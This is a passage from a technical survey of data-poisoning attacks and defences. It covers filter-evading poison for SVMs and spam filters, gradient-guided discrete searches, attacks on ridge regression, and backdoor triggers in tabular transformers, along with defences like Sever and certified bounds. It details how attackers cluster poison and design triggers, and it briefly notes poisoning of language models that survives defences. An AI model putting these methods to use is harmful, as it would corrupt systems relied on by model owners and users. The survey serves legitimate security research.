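The nearest-neighbour, low-rank and loss filters can miss poison that comes in small groups of similar examples. An email with at least five near-copies in the training set has five close neighbours, however different it is from genuine mail. A large enough group of near-copies can become one of the main patterns that the low-rank filter uses. The model is also more likely to fit a group than a single odd email, because fitting one member fits them all, and this lowers the group's loss. Koh and colleagues therefore placed the poison in tight clusters.

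Clustering does not help against the distance and slab filters, because 3% poison cannot shift the class centres very far. The attacker instead includes these filters' limits in the optimisation.

Koh and colleagues prove that, for some models, an attacker can concentrate all the poison at two points without making it less effective. Their theorem concerns a defender who keeps only the examples in a fixed feasible set, then trains a two-class SVM or a logistic regression (a linear model that outputs probabilities). The permitted vectors in each class must form a convex set, which means that any average of permitted vectors is also permitted. If the attacker can produce certain parameters with some number of poisoned examples, they can produce the same parameters with copies of just two vectors, one from each class. The total number of copies is no larger than the original number of poisoned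 examples, although it may include a fraction of a copy.

The reason is easiest to see for an SVM. When training finishes, the parameters $\theta$ satisfy

$$\lambda\theta+\sum_{\text{clean}}\nabla\ell(\theta;x,y)+\sum_{\text{poison}}\nabla\ell(\theta;x,y)=0,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Only one $\theta$ satisfies this equation, because the penalty makes the total loss strictly convex. The poison therefore affects the model only through the sum of its gradients, and any other poison with the same sum at this $\theta$ produces the same model.

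A poisoned example with a positive label contributes $-x$ to the sum if it is on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and nothing if it is safely on the right side. The attacker can drop the examples that contribute nothing and replace each of the others with their average, which leaves the sum unchanged. The average is a permitted vector because the set is convex, and it is also on the wrong side or too close because all the examples in it are. The same argument applies to the negative examples. An example exactly on the edge of the margin can contribute part of its vector, which is why there can be fractional copies. In logistic regression the contributions vary in strength, so the proof uses a weighted average.

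Word counts don't form a convex set. If one email contains "meeting" once and another is identical except that it leaves the word out, their average contains "meeting" 0.5 times. The theorem therefore covers the relaxed problem, before rounding, and does not show that two valid emails are enough. Carathéodory's theorem, the general geometric result behind the proof, guarantees only that with whole-number vectors the attacker needs at most one more distinct email than there are features. Enron has more than 5,000 features, so this guarantee doesn't help an attacker with 124 emails.

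Randomised rounding avoids much of this difficulty. It turns copies of one fractional vector into different valid emails whose average, which is what matters in the proof, is close to that vector. But these emails are no longer close together. As a compromise, Koh and colleagues rounded fewer vectors and used each result two or three times. With three copies each, the 124 Enron emails would contain about 41 distinct word-count vectors. An email's fifth-nearest neighbour would still be a different rounding, so repetition reduces the spread but doesn't eliminate it.

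The theorem also treats the filter as fixed, whereas a real defender fits it to data that include the poison. Koh and colleagues expect this to help clustered poison, since the fitted filter tends to shift in a way that makes it more likely to keep those points.

A defender could delete repeated examples. Koh and colleagues reply that an attacker can add a little random noise to each copy, as randomised rounding already does. This works less well once the attacker repeats each rounded vector, because deleting identical vectors would remove half to two-thirds of the poison. Reordering the words would make the emails differ as text, but their word counts would still match.

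### What the attacks achieved

Koh and colleagues tested three ways of computing the poison. One of them, the influence attack, follows the gradient, much like the 2012 attack by Biggio and colleagues, but it moves only two vectors and returns each to the nearest permitted vector after every step.

The other two attacks begin with decoy parameters, a deliberately bad model that the attacker wants the defender to learn. The attacker finds these by training on the clean data together with test examples with switched labels. The KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum, puts the decoy into the balance equation above and looks for two poison vectors that come closest to satisfying it. The min-max attack adapts the method of Steinhardt and colleagues, which repeatedly adds the permitted example with the highest loss. The adapted version considers only examples that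 the decoy fits well, so the poison will have a low loss if the defender's model ends close to the decoy.

With 3% poison, the attacks produced these error rates:

| Attack | Enron (3% clean error) | IMDB (12% clean error) | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | Too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

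In this comparison, the attacker calculates the filters' limits once, from the clean data. The influence attack does somewhat better if the attacker updates the limits as the poison changes. Koh and colleagues report the attack's error on Enron as 21% in their text and 23% in a figure caption, without explaining the difference.

Adding real emails with their labels switched did much less damage than adding emails whose words the attacker had also chosen. It raised the Enron error by just 2 percentage points, even when the defender used only the distance filter.

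Koh and colleagues also tested their attack without some of its improvements. A basic influence attack with plain randomised rounding never raised the Enron error above 10%. It lacked the linear constraints, the clustering and the smoothing of the SVM's loss, so the test does not show how much of the difference came from rounding. Removing only the linear constraints reduced the error by a few percentage points.

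The decoy mattered more than the linear constraints in the min-max attack. Without it, the attack reached only 10.0% error on Enron, even with the constraints and repeated copies, because the loss filter caught much of the poison. An attacker who allows for the distance added by rounding can still fail if the defended model doesn't fit the poison.

The distance filter was essential to protecting the classifier, because without it an attacker could move poison arbitrarily far away. The slab filter reduced the error by a few points, as did the loss filter on Enron. The low-rank and nearest-neighbour filters added almost no protection.

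The filters seem to reduce the damage. The min-max attack added about 21 percentage points to the error on Enron despite the filters, while Suya and colleagues measured an increase of more than 30 points without a filter. However, the two studies used different set-ups.

### What the attacker had to know

The attacker in these experiments works in the white-box setting and can choose the poison's labels. The attacker also knows the test set, which matters because the decoys are made from switched test examples. On Enron, the attacker tries dozens of decoys and keeps the one that causes the most test errors, and Koh and colleagues report the error on those same 1,035 test emails. An attacker with a different sample of mail could use the same method, but would probably do less damage to emails outside that sample.

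Knowledge of the training procedure mattered mainly against the loss filter. In one experiment, the attacker prepared for an SVM but the defender trained a logistic regression. In another, the defender made only one pass through the data instead of training until the loss stopped falling. In both cases, the attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter reduced the damage significantly because its scores depend on the trained model, which the attacker has to predict correctly.

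When the defender used a tenth of the expected regularisation strength, the min-max attack still reached 22% error against the distance filter, while the influence attack fell below 10%. Stronger regularisation generally increased the error against this filter. Although regularisation limits how much any single example can change the model, it also makes it harder for the model to fit the clean and the poisoned emails together, so the model can misclassify more of the clean ones.

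Some of the rules favoured the defender. The same poison had to get past every filter, and the attacker did not try to make the filters delete useful clean emails. But Koh and colleagues did not test a defender who ran several filters together.

All the evidence comes from linear models. The two-point theorem relies on a convex loss, and so does the claim that the defender will find the one set of parameters the attacker planned for. A neural network trained on the same data from a different random starting point can end up with different parameters, so poison that works in one run may fail in the next.

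### Later defences

Two later papers explain the weakness of outlier removal differently. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) describes the filters as brittle because their scores depend on the training data or the model, both of which the attacker can influence. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) attributes the weakness to the assumption that poison lies far from clean data. Both papers recommend changing how the model trains.

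A defender with some trusted data can keep the poison from influencing the filter by fitting it only to that data. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) studies distance and slab filters fitted to clean examples that the attacker cannot alter. Such filters would probably do little against the attacks above, which hardly depend on shifting the class centres and succeed even when the attacker plans for a filter fitted to clean data. Trusted data should help the nearest-neighbour filter more, because poisoned examples could no longer count as each other's neighbours.

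Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, took a different approach and looked for outliers among the gradients. Their defence first trains a model on all the data. It then calculates how each example would change the parameters, subtracts the average and finds the direction $v$ in which these gradients $g_i$ vary most. The score of each example is

$$\tau_i=\bigl((g_i-\bar g)^{\top}v\bigr)^2.$$

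Sever deletes some of the highest-scoring examples, retrains the model and repeats until the total score is low enough. A small amount of poison can change a model substantially only if the poisoned examples' gradients are large and point in much the same direction, which is the pattern Sever detects. Clustering should therefore help the attacker less against Sever, since near-identical emails have near-identical gradients.

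Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on Enron with attacks from Koh's group. At 1% poison, the error was about 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for simpler filters and 3% without poison. They also proved that the error guarantee does not get worse as the number of features grows, provided the gradients of the clean data do not vary too much. This is useful for text, where large vocabularies produce many features. But the poison still more than doubled the error, and the attacks had been designed to evade other filters. Koh and colleagues suggested attacking Sever directly as future work.

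More recent attacks take detection into account. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) studies models that predict a number, and lets the attacker do less damage in order to be harder to detect. It compares Sever and three other defences with a new one, BayesClean, which uses the uncertainty of a model's predictions to find suspicious examples. BayesClean was most useful when the attacker tried to avoid detection and the poison rate was high, but was less effective at protecting neural networks. For language models, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports poisoned training data that survived all 11 data-level defences tested.

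Other researchers try to prove a limit on the damage without identifying the poison. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train on random subsets of the data and add random noise to features and labels, which limits how much a given amount of poison can change the prediction. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) instead calculates bounds on what poison could do to a given training procedure. These bounds are always valid but may be looser than necessary. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims to make them exact for standard training, and presents its method as the first general one to do so.

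A guarantee of this kind holds whatever method the attacker uses. If it covers every real-valued change up to a certain size, it also covers rounded and clustered poison within that limit. However, it may be as pessimistic as the relaxed bound in the previous section.

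## Searching discrete feature values directly

An attacker can avoid rounding by considering only valid vectors from the start, much as the greedy methods of Naveiro and colleagues did with whole copies of records. The attacker then measures the damage that a real training example would do. But measuring that damage exactly requires retraining the model for each vector, so a practical attack can test only a small fraction of the valid vectors.

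### Spam full of ordinary words

The 2008 attack on the spam filter SpamBayes needs no search. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues worked out from the filter's formula that the most harmful valid vector is the email that contains every word.

SpamBayes treats each word as a yes/no feature and gives it a score:

$$P_S(w)=\frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S+N_H(w)/N_H}.$$

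Here $N_S$ is the number of spam emails in the training set and $N_S(w)$ is how many contain the word $w$. $N_H$ and $N_H(w)$ are the same counts for legitimate mail. The score is 1 for a word found only in spam, 0 for a word found only in legitimate mail, and 0.5 for a word equally common in both. If few training emails contain the word, the filter moves its score towards a default value. To classify a new email, the filter combines the scores of its most telling words, up to 150 of them, into a number between 0 and 1. By default, it labels an email legitimate up to 0.15, spam above 0.9 and "unsure" in between.

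Suppose the training set has 5,000 legitimate emails and 5,000 spam emails, and the name of a project occurs in 20 of the legitimate emails and 2 of the spam emails. Ignoring the adjustment for rare words, the name scores 0.09, which is good evidence that an email is legitimate. The attacker then sends 101 emails containing the name, and the victim trains on them as spam. The name now occurs in 103 of 5,101 spam emails and scores 0.83. A more common word, found in 500 legitimate emails and 50 spam emails, also starts at 0.09, but the same attack raises it only to 0.23. The attack therefore affects words that are rare in the clean data most.

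Adding a word to an attack email doesn't change the scores of the other words, so the attacker doesn't have to choose between them. Nelson and colleagues also note that raising a word's score never lowers the overall score of a new email that contains it. Each extra word therefore either helps the attacker or makes no difference, and an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include every word. With yes/no features, the resulting email is the vector in which every entry is 1, which is already valid.

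No email can contain every possible word, so Nelson and colleagues used two long lists: an English dictionary of 98,568 words and the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. They assumed that the attacker could write any message body but had little control over the headers, which they left empty. They drew unpoisoned training sets of 10,000 emails, half of them spam, from a public collection of 92,189.

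With 101 attack emails (1% of messages), the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The dictionary was less effective because it lacks slang and common misspellings.

The poison rate is much higher when counted in tokens, the words and other pieces into which the filter splits an email. With 204 attack emails, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the clean mail. With 101 emails the figure would be about 3.2, so the attacker supplied roughly three-quarters of all tokens. A simple limit on message length would stop such emails. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance but consider the number of messages easier to notice.

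An attacker who knows something about a particular email can write much shorter poison. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who sends spam containing the names of a rival's products and staff so that the rival's bid will go to the spam folder. They simulated this with 300 attack emails, 5,000 clean ones and 20 target emails. Guessing 30% of each target's words was enough to change the classification of 60% of the targets.

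The shorter attack is also harder to filter out. Nelson and colleagues tested a defence that trains a small filter with and without each email and rejects the email if it causes too many mistakes. In a preliminary test, the defence caught every email from the word-list attacks and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not identify the emails aimed at a single target, because the message they harm may not have arrived yet.

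### Using the gradient to choose which neighbours to test

Most models do not treat each feature separately. In an SVM, for example, changing one word in a poisoned email can change the weights of many other words. For such cases, *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) suggests a search that uses the gradient only as a guide.

The attacker starts from a valid example, computes the gradient, and shortlists the features with the steepest slopes. Changing one shortlisted feature at a time, in the direction indicated by the gradient, gives a set of valid neighbours. The attacker retrains the model with each neighbour, moves to the one that does the most damage, and repeats the process until no neighbour increases the damage. With a shortlist of ten, each move requires retraining the model ten times, however many features there are.

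For example, suppose a poisoned example has four yes/no features, currently $(1,0,1,0)$, and that the model's loss after retraining is

$$W(x)=10-2x_1+(6x_2-5x_2^2)+(8x_3^2-13x_3)+4x_4.$$

A real attacker would not have such a simple formula. At the current vector $W=3$, and the four possible flips compare as follows:

| Feature | Current value | Slope | Change in $W$ predicted from the slope | Actual change |
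|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | 0 | +6 | +6 | +1 |
| 3 | 1 | +3 | −3 | +5 |
| 4 | 0 | +4 | +4 | +4 |

With a shortlist of two, the attacker tests features 2 and 4. Flipping feature 2 gives $W=4$ and flipping feature 4 gives $W=7$, so the attacker moves to $(1,0,1,1)$. An attacker who followed the largest slope without testing would have flipped feature 2 and raised $W$ by 1 instead of 4.

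The gradient ranks feature 2 too high because it measures only the start of the change. The slope falls steadily from 6 when the feature is 0 to −4 when it is 1. Something similar can happen with an SVM. Adding a tenth of a word might leave a poisoned email close enough to the boundary to affect it, while adding the whole word moves the email far enough onto the correct side that it has no effect.

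Testing the neighbours corrects this mistake but not the one about feature 3. Removing feature 3 would do more damage than any other flip, but the attacker never tests this because the feature's slope suggests that removal would reduce the damage.

This formula also leaves out interactions between flips. *EvA* (2025), which proposes a gradient-free attack on graphs, points out that two flips may each appear to change the loss in one direction but change it in the opposite direction when made together. A search that changes one feature at a time can also stop too early, at a vector that no single flip improves but a pair of flips would.

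Xiao and colleagues tested poisoning on a detector of malicious PDF files. Each of the 114 features was the count of one keyword in the file's internal structure, capped at 20 and divided by 20, so the valid values were multiples of 0.05. The training set had 300 files. One of the models they attacked was LASSO, a linear model that selects features by setting many of its weights to exactly zero.

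Adding 75 poisoned files, or 20% of the enlarged training set, raised LASSO's error from 2% to about 20%. Copying random files and switching their labels did much less damage. Less than 5% poison was also enough to make LASSO's selection of keywords almost random. Two random sets of 30 keywords from 114 share about 8 on average, and the sets selected before and after poisoning shared little more than that. The attack worked about as well when the attacker computed it from a different sample of files.

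However, these results are weak evidence for the neighbour search. Xiao and colleagues describe it in one paragraph and do not say whether their experiments used it or their main algorithm, which moves through real values between 0 and 1. If they used the main algorithm, some poisoned files may have had fractional keyword counts, such as 7.4.

### How much the gradient's mistakes matter

Better evidence comes from attacks on graphs, where each yes/no feature records whether two nodes are linked, such as whether two accounts are friends. In *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) studied models that classify a graph's nodes. Their attacker trains a surrogate model and changes up to 5% of the links before the victim model is trained.

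At each step, the attacker uses the ordinary gradient to shortlist 64 links, then averages each link's slope at five points between 0 and 1 to approximate the effect of the whole flip. For feature 2 in the four-bit example, the slopes at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Their average is 0, much closer to the true gain of 1 than the original slope of 6. Feature 4 still has an average of 4, so the ranking is now correct. This takes less computation than Xiao and colleagues' method because the surrogate stays fixed while the attacker scores the shortlist, and needs retraining only once for each changed link.

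Liu and colleagues also ran the attack without the shortlist and the averaging. The victim's accuracy was about 0.8 percentage points higher on average across eight tests, so the attack was slightly weaker, though in one test the simpler version did a little more damage. Errors in the gradient therefore made this attack only a little less effective.

Ignoring the yes/no requirement until the end can cost more. In *BinarizedAttack* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2021), the attacker changes links so that a system for detecting suspicious accounts no longer flags certain nodes. The paper compares three methods:

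- The greedy method repeatedly flips the link with the largest gradient.
- The relaxed method lets all links take real values, then flips those that changed most.
- BinarizedAttack keeps a real-valued score for each possible link and adjusts it gradually, but always measures the damage on a graph of whole links. A link flips when its score passes 0.5.

On five graphs of about 1,000 nodes each, the greedy method and BinarizedAttack reduced the targets' suspicion scores by up to 90% while changing less than 5% of the links. The relaxed method had little effect in several cases. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the conversion back to whole links, which can undo much of the optimisation. They tested only a simple conversion, so a relaxed method with a better one might work better.

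### Adding poison in rounds

*Manipulating Predictions over Discrete Inputs in Machine Teaching* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar search to targeted attacks on a single record. In machine teaching, a teacher who knows how a model learns chooses training examples that lead it to a desired result. A poisoning attacker does the same for a harmful purpose, as *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* had already pointed out.

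Wu and colleagues' method, discrete machine teaching, works in rounds:

1. The attacker finds the $k$ training records most similar to the target. Similarity depends on how many of the features present in either record are present in both.
2. The attacker copies these records and changes a limited number of features in each copy. The gradient supplies a shortlist of changes, and a score decides which of them to make.
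3. The attacker adds the copies to the training set, retrains the model and checks the target's label. If it has not changed, the next round begins with the enlarged training set.

The score uses the current model, so the attacker retrains once per round instead of once per candidate. Wu and colleagues tried two scores. The distance score ranks copies higher when the model's output for them is close to its output for the target. The alignment score ranks copies higher when training on them would shift the model's parameters in the same direction as training on the target with the attacker's chosen label.

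The attacker needs to know the training data and the model's architecture, and must be able to obtain gradients from the model. The experiments used three datasets, called EHR (electronic health records), MALWARE and IPS. With the smallest rounds tested, the attacks needed these amounts of poison on average, as a share of the dataset:

| Dataset | Copies per round | Distance score | Alignment score |
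|---|---|---|---|
| EHR | 10 | 1.51% | 1.21% |
| MALWARE | 100 | 7.12% | 5.72% |
| IPS | 40 | 8.47% | 8.15% |

With the alignment score, the attack on EHR took about 8 rounds, or 78 modified records. On MALWARE it took more than 11 rounds, so the attacker added about 1,140 records to change a single prediction. Larger rounds were less efficient, probably because the attacker had fewer chances to respond to the retrained model. With 400 copies per round, the MALWARE attack needed 16.27% poison.

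Wu and colleagues compared discrete machine teaching with two attacks designed for images. Poison Frogs alters a training image until the model's internal representation of it resembles that of the target. Witches' Brew alters training images so that their gradients point in the direction the attacker wants, which is also the idea behind the alignment score. Both attacks produce real-valued features, which Wu and colleagues rounded to valid values. At the same poison rate, discrete machine teaching changed the target's label more often than either attack.

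The comparison was not entirely fair to the image attacks. Discrete machine teaching can choose new records after each round of retraining, whereas the baselines had to use a fixed number of poisoned records. When Wu and colleagues added all the poison at once, their own method did worse than it did with rounds. Some of its advantage therefore comes from the rounds rather than from how it handles discrete values.

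The image attacks also did not account for rounding until the end. The paper's main text describes no other adaptation or tuning for discrete data and does not mention randomised rounding. The experiment is good evidence that an image attack followed by simple rounding works poorly on such records, but a relaxed attack designed to account for rounding might do considerably better. When Wu and colleagues used the same methods to correct a model's mistakes instead of causing them, the differences between methods were small.

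### Exact optimisation and its limits

With any of these searches, the attacker cannot tell how much better the best valid attack would be. In *Generating Poisoning Attacks Against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025) try to find that attack by exact optimisation. The victim trains a ridge regression, a linear model that predicts a number and is fitted with a penalty on large weights. Some features are numerical and others are categorical, such as a house's neighbourhood. Each categorical feature becomes a group of 0/1 variables, exactly one of which must be 1.

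The problem has the same two levels as the general recipe for computing poison. At the upper level, the attacker chooses the features of $q$ poisoned examples to make the model's predictions on the $n$ clean examples as wrong as possible:

$$\max_{p_1,\dots,p_q}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f_{\theta^\star}(z_i)-y_i\bigr)^2.$$

Here $z_i$ is a clean feature vector, $y_i$ is the correct value, and $p_k$ is a poisoned vector that must satisfy the rules for categories. Numerical features can take any value from 0 to 1. At the lower level, the victim fits the model to all $n+q$ examples, which determines the parameters $\theta^\star$.

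Ridge regression makes it possible to combine the two levels. Its training loss has a single lowest point, where all the derivatives are zero, so the weights $w$ must satisfy

$$\frac{1}{n+q}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f_\theta(z_i)-y_i\bigr)z_i+\sum_{k=1}^{q}\bigl(f_\theta(p_k)-y_k\bigr)p_k\right]+\lambda w=0,$$

where $y_k$ is the label of a poisoned example and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. A similar equation covers the model's constant term. Adding these equations as constraints replaces the victim's training, and the attacker is left with one optimisation problem.

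This is much like the balance equation in Koh and colleagues' KKT attack, except that they chose the parameters in advance, while here the parameters and the poison are both unknown. The prediction $f_\theta(p_k)$ contains the product of $w$ and $p_k$, and the equation multiplies it by $p_k$ again, which gives products of three unknowns. These are very hard for optimisation software to handle, particularly when some of the unknowns must be 0 or 1.

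The solver Gurobi found the best attack only for toy problems with one poisoned example and at most two features of each type. With three poisoned examples, it was slow to improve on its first solutions. On datasets of the size used in earlier research, it did not get past the first stage of the calculation.

Guedes-Ayala and colleagues therefore use a heuristic for larger problems. It first improves the numerical features in small batches while keeping the categories fixed. Then, for each poisoned example in turn, it considers two sets of categories, one with the highest-weight option in every category, which gives the highest possible prediction, and one with the lowest. It selects the set whose prediction is further from the example's label. If the change helps the attack, it retrains the model; otherwise, it restores the old categories. Finally, it improves the numerical features again.

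Testing only two combinations avoids a large search. The larger house-price dataset has 19 categorical features, which would allow more than 500,000 combinations even with only two options each. For a fixed model, one of the two extremes always gives the poisoned example its largest possible error. But that example may not do the most damage after retraining, so the heuristic can miss better attacks. It can also produce a combination of options that no real house has, because the rules apply to each category separately.

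The experiments used this dataset and a healthcare dataset with 3 numerical and 38 categorical features. Each had 300 training examples, and the poison rate ranged from 4% to 20%. The benchmark was a 2021 attack by Şuvak and colleagues that optimises only the numerical features. They had also tried treating categories as real values and converting them back, but found no improvement.

On unseen house prices, the new attack caused a mean squared error 4% to 6% higher than the benchmark did. On unseen healthcare data, the increase was 1% to 4%. The new attack took up to about 50% longer to compute.

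Better handling of categories explains only part of the gain on house prices. In a separate test on the training data, the new way of optimising numerical features alone raised the error by 1.7% to 6.0%, compared with 4.9% to 8.8% for the complete method. The categories and the second numerical step therefore seem to add about two or three percentage points. On the healthcare data, the new numerical method alone made almost no difference, so nearly all of the gain probably comes from the categories, although it is small for a dataset of mostly categories.

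The defender's settings had a larger effect. The main experiments used the penalty on large weights that worked best on clean data. When Guedes-Ayala and colleagues weakened that penalty, the advantage over the benchmark on unseen house prices rose to between 11% and 31%.

Guedes-Ayala and colleagues do not know how close any of these attacks is to the best possible one. They suggest adding upper bounds on how much stronger an undiscovered attack could be, but leave this to future work.

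## Categorical columns and how they are encoded

Many columns in real tables contain labels, such as an applicant's occupation or a plot's soil type, instead of quantities. The exact attack on ridge regression in the previous section used one common encoding for such columns, but the victim can use others and usually chooses one after the attacker has supplied the data.

### Three encodings of the same column

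Suppose a table of loan applications records home ownership as "mortgage", "own" or "rent".

| Category | One-hot | Ordinal | Learned embedding (invented values) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mortgage | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | (0.8, −0.1) |
| own | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | (0.7, 0.3) |
| rent | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | (−0.5, 0.2) |

One-hot encoding turns the column into three 0/1 features, one for each category, and exactly one of them must be 1. Ordinal encoding assigns each category an integer, in this case in alphabetical order. With a learned embedding, the model stores a short list of real numbers for each category and adjusts it during training, as language models do for tokens.

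An attacker who relaxes the one-hot features may end up with (0.6, 0.4, 0). The entries add up to 1, but this is not a valid category, because nobody can enter 60% "mortgage" and 40% "own" on a form. If the attacker applies randomised rounding to each entry separately, the result is (1, 1, 0) with probability 0.24 and (0, 0, 0) with probability 0.24, so nearly half the rounded rows are invalid. The attacker can instead pick one category for the whole group, "mortgage" with probability 0.6 and "own" with probability 0.4. This always gives a valid row, and the average is still (0.6, 0.4, 0).

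Any two one-hot categories are $\sqrt2$ apart. Ordinal codes create differences that may mean nothing, although the order does carry information for loan grades from A to G. Alphabetical codes put "mortgage" and "rent" 2 apart, with "own" halfway between them, so an attack that gradually raises the number from "mortgage" to "rent" passes through the unrelated category "own". An outlier filter that measures distance may therefore score the same poisoned row differently under different encodings.

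Distances between learned embeddings reflect what was useful to the model in training. In the table, "mortgage" and "own" are about 0.4 apart, while "rent" is at least 1.2 from either. An attacker can't look these distances up in advance, because training produces them and the poison affects them. The points between two embeddings also don't match any category. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, note that existing optimisation procedures cannot deal with categorical features directly. They study the robustness of finished models, but a poisoning attacker has the same difficulty.

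### A backdoor in a single column

An attacker can avoid optimisation altogether by writing a fixed value into a column. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Tabdoor*, tested this on neural networks designed for tables. Their attacker has the training data but does not know the model. In a small share of the rows, the attacker changes the label to a target class and sets one column to

$$v=\max+0.1\,(\max-\min),$$

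which is 10% beyond the column's range. In a column that runs from 0 to 50, the trigger is 55.

The main experiments used three transformer-based models (TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer) and three datasets. The first dataset had 581,012 plots of forest in seven classes. The second, HIGGS, had 11 million simulated particle collisions. The third had 588,892 loans from the lending platform Lending Club, divided into good and bad investments. The success rate is the share of test rows that the model assigns to the target class once they contain the trigger.

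With 3% poison, even the least effective numerical column gave a success rate of about 100% on all three models. Some columns needed far less poison. On HIGGS, FT-Transformer learned a trigger in one column almost perfectly from about 20 poisoned rows (0.005%), but did not learn a trigger in another column even from 20 times as many. Accuracy on clean data hardly changed. The attack also worked on XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, although its success rate on HIGGS was only 96% with 1% poison.

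Most of this evidence concerns numerical columns, but in the loan data Pleiter and colleagues had converted categories into whole-number codes. Their triggers included grade 8 and sub-grade 39. Lending Club had only seven grades, A to G, and 35 sub-grades, so neither code corresponds to a real category. An attacker can put these values into an encoded table but not into the raw records. Pleiter and colleagues acknowledge that categorical columns may not allow out-of-range values.

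They therefore also tested a trigger made of ordinary values. It set three columns to their most common values, a combination that none of the clean rows contained. This also worked, but needed up to 3% poison. In a revised version of the paper, *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) compared several choices of trigger value and found that each column's minimum worked best. With the minimum values, 0.4% poison was enough for a success rate of about 100% in almost every test.

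A high attack success rate can be misleading when the trigger uses common values. On HIGGS, clean models assigned nearly 90% of test rows to the target class when those rows had the three common values, so only the increase above that level is due to the poison.

The attack is harder if the attacker cannot change labels and must use rows that already belong to the target class. In the forest data, that class had only 6,075 training rows. The attack needed about 121 poisoned rows on TabNet instead of 37, and it never got above 75% on SAINT, even when the attacker altered every row in the class.

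### Binning, scaling and rare categories

Cleaning and encoding often involve further steps that could affect such triggers. These experiments offer some support for the point about scaling below, but the rest is inference from how the steps work.

Scaling subtracts one number from every value in a column and divides the result by another, so different values stay different. A trigger should therefore survive scaling. Pleiter and colleagues list standardisation, a common form of scaling, among their preprocessing steps.

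Binning replaces each number with a range. One of the forest triggers was an elevation of 4,057 metres, which is higher than any real plot in the data. If the victim sorts elevations into bands, the trigger shares the top band with real high plots, whose correct labels make the backdoor harder to learn. If the model learns it anyway, it will misclassify those plots too, and the victim may notice the loss of accuracy. Binning could also weaken a trigger made of three common values, since a unique combination of exact values may become common after binning.

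Many pipelines merge rare categories into "other", but this may not remove a trigger based on a rare category, because the victim normally counts the rows after the poison has been added. If a category has only five genuine rows in a table of 100,000, 1% poison adds it to 1,000 rows, and a rule that merges categories with fewer than 100 rows would not merge it. The rule works better if the poison rate is very low or the counts come from trusted data.

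The same applies to values the encoder has not seen before. If the victim builds the list of categories from the poisoned training set, the list includes even invented categories. If the list is fixed in advance, the encoder maps an invented category to "unknown". The backdoor might still survive, because the model can learn to associate "unknown" with the target class. Any unlisted value would then activate it, including a genuine customer's spelling mistake. If the training data already contain many such mistakes with correct labels, the association will be weaker.

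### One perturbation for every column

Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, let the attacker optimise a trigger across all columns, including categorical ones. Tajalli and colleagues presented the work at NDSS, a computer security symposium, in February 2026. The attack has six steps:

1. The attacker converts every category to a number between 0 and 1 based on how common it is.
2. The attacker trains a model of their own on the converted table.
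3. Using that model's gradients, the attacker computes one perturbation $\delta$, a list with one number for each column, that pushes rows towards the target class.
4. The attacker adds $\delta$ to a random share of the rows, clips any value that leaves its column's range, and changes the labels to the target class.
5. The attacker rounds each converted category to the nearest valid number and looks up the category it stands for. The table now contains ordinary categories again.
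6. The victim encodes this table in the usual way and trains a model on it.

If a category occurs $c$ times and the most common one in its column occurs $c_{\max}$ times, the conversion in the first step is

$$r=\frac{c_{\max}-c}{c_{\max}-1}.$$

The most common category becomes 0, and rarer ones get numbers closer to 1. Categories with equal counts get slightly different numbers so that the attacker can reverse the conversion. In Tajalli and colleagues' example, categories A, B, C and D occur 50, 50, 30 and 20 times. The table also shows the effect of two possible perturbations.

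| Category | Converted value | After adding 0.1 | After adding 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | B | C |
| B | 0.01 | B | C |
| C | 0.4082 | C | D |
| D | 0.6122 | D | D |

The same perturbation can therefore change different rows in different ways. Rounding removes almost all of the smaller perturbation's effect, so that only rows in category A change. A large enough perturbation would move every row to D, the rarest category, making the trigger a fixed value. The distances between categories are as arbitrary as those between ordinal codes. A and B are neighbours only because they are equally common. But the encoding lets the attacker move values along a single scale, and each move ends at a valid category.

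To find $\delta$, the attacker minimises the average over the selected rows of

$$-\log f_t(\hat x)+\beta\,\lVert\hat x-m\rVert_1+\lambda\,\lVert\hat x-m\rVert_2^2,\qquad \hat x=\operatorname{clip}(x+\delta).$$

Here $f_t(\hat x)$ is the probability that the attacker's model assigns to the target class, and $m$ contains the most common value of each column. Tajalli and colleagues set both $\beta$ and $\lambda$ to 0.1. The last two terms penalise a row's distance from the most common values rather than from its own original values, so the poisoned rows should look typical of the table even if the attacker has changed them heavily.

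The paper's text places the rounding after the optimisation, but its pseudocode rounds the categorical entries of $\delta$ after every step. Rounding at every step could stop the attack from changing categories at all, because it would cancel any step smaller than half the gap to the next valid number.

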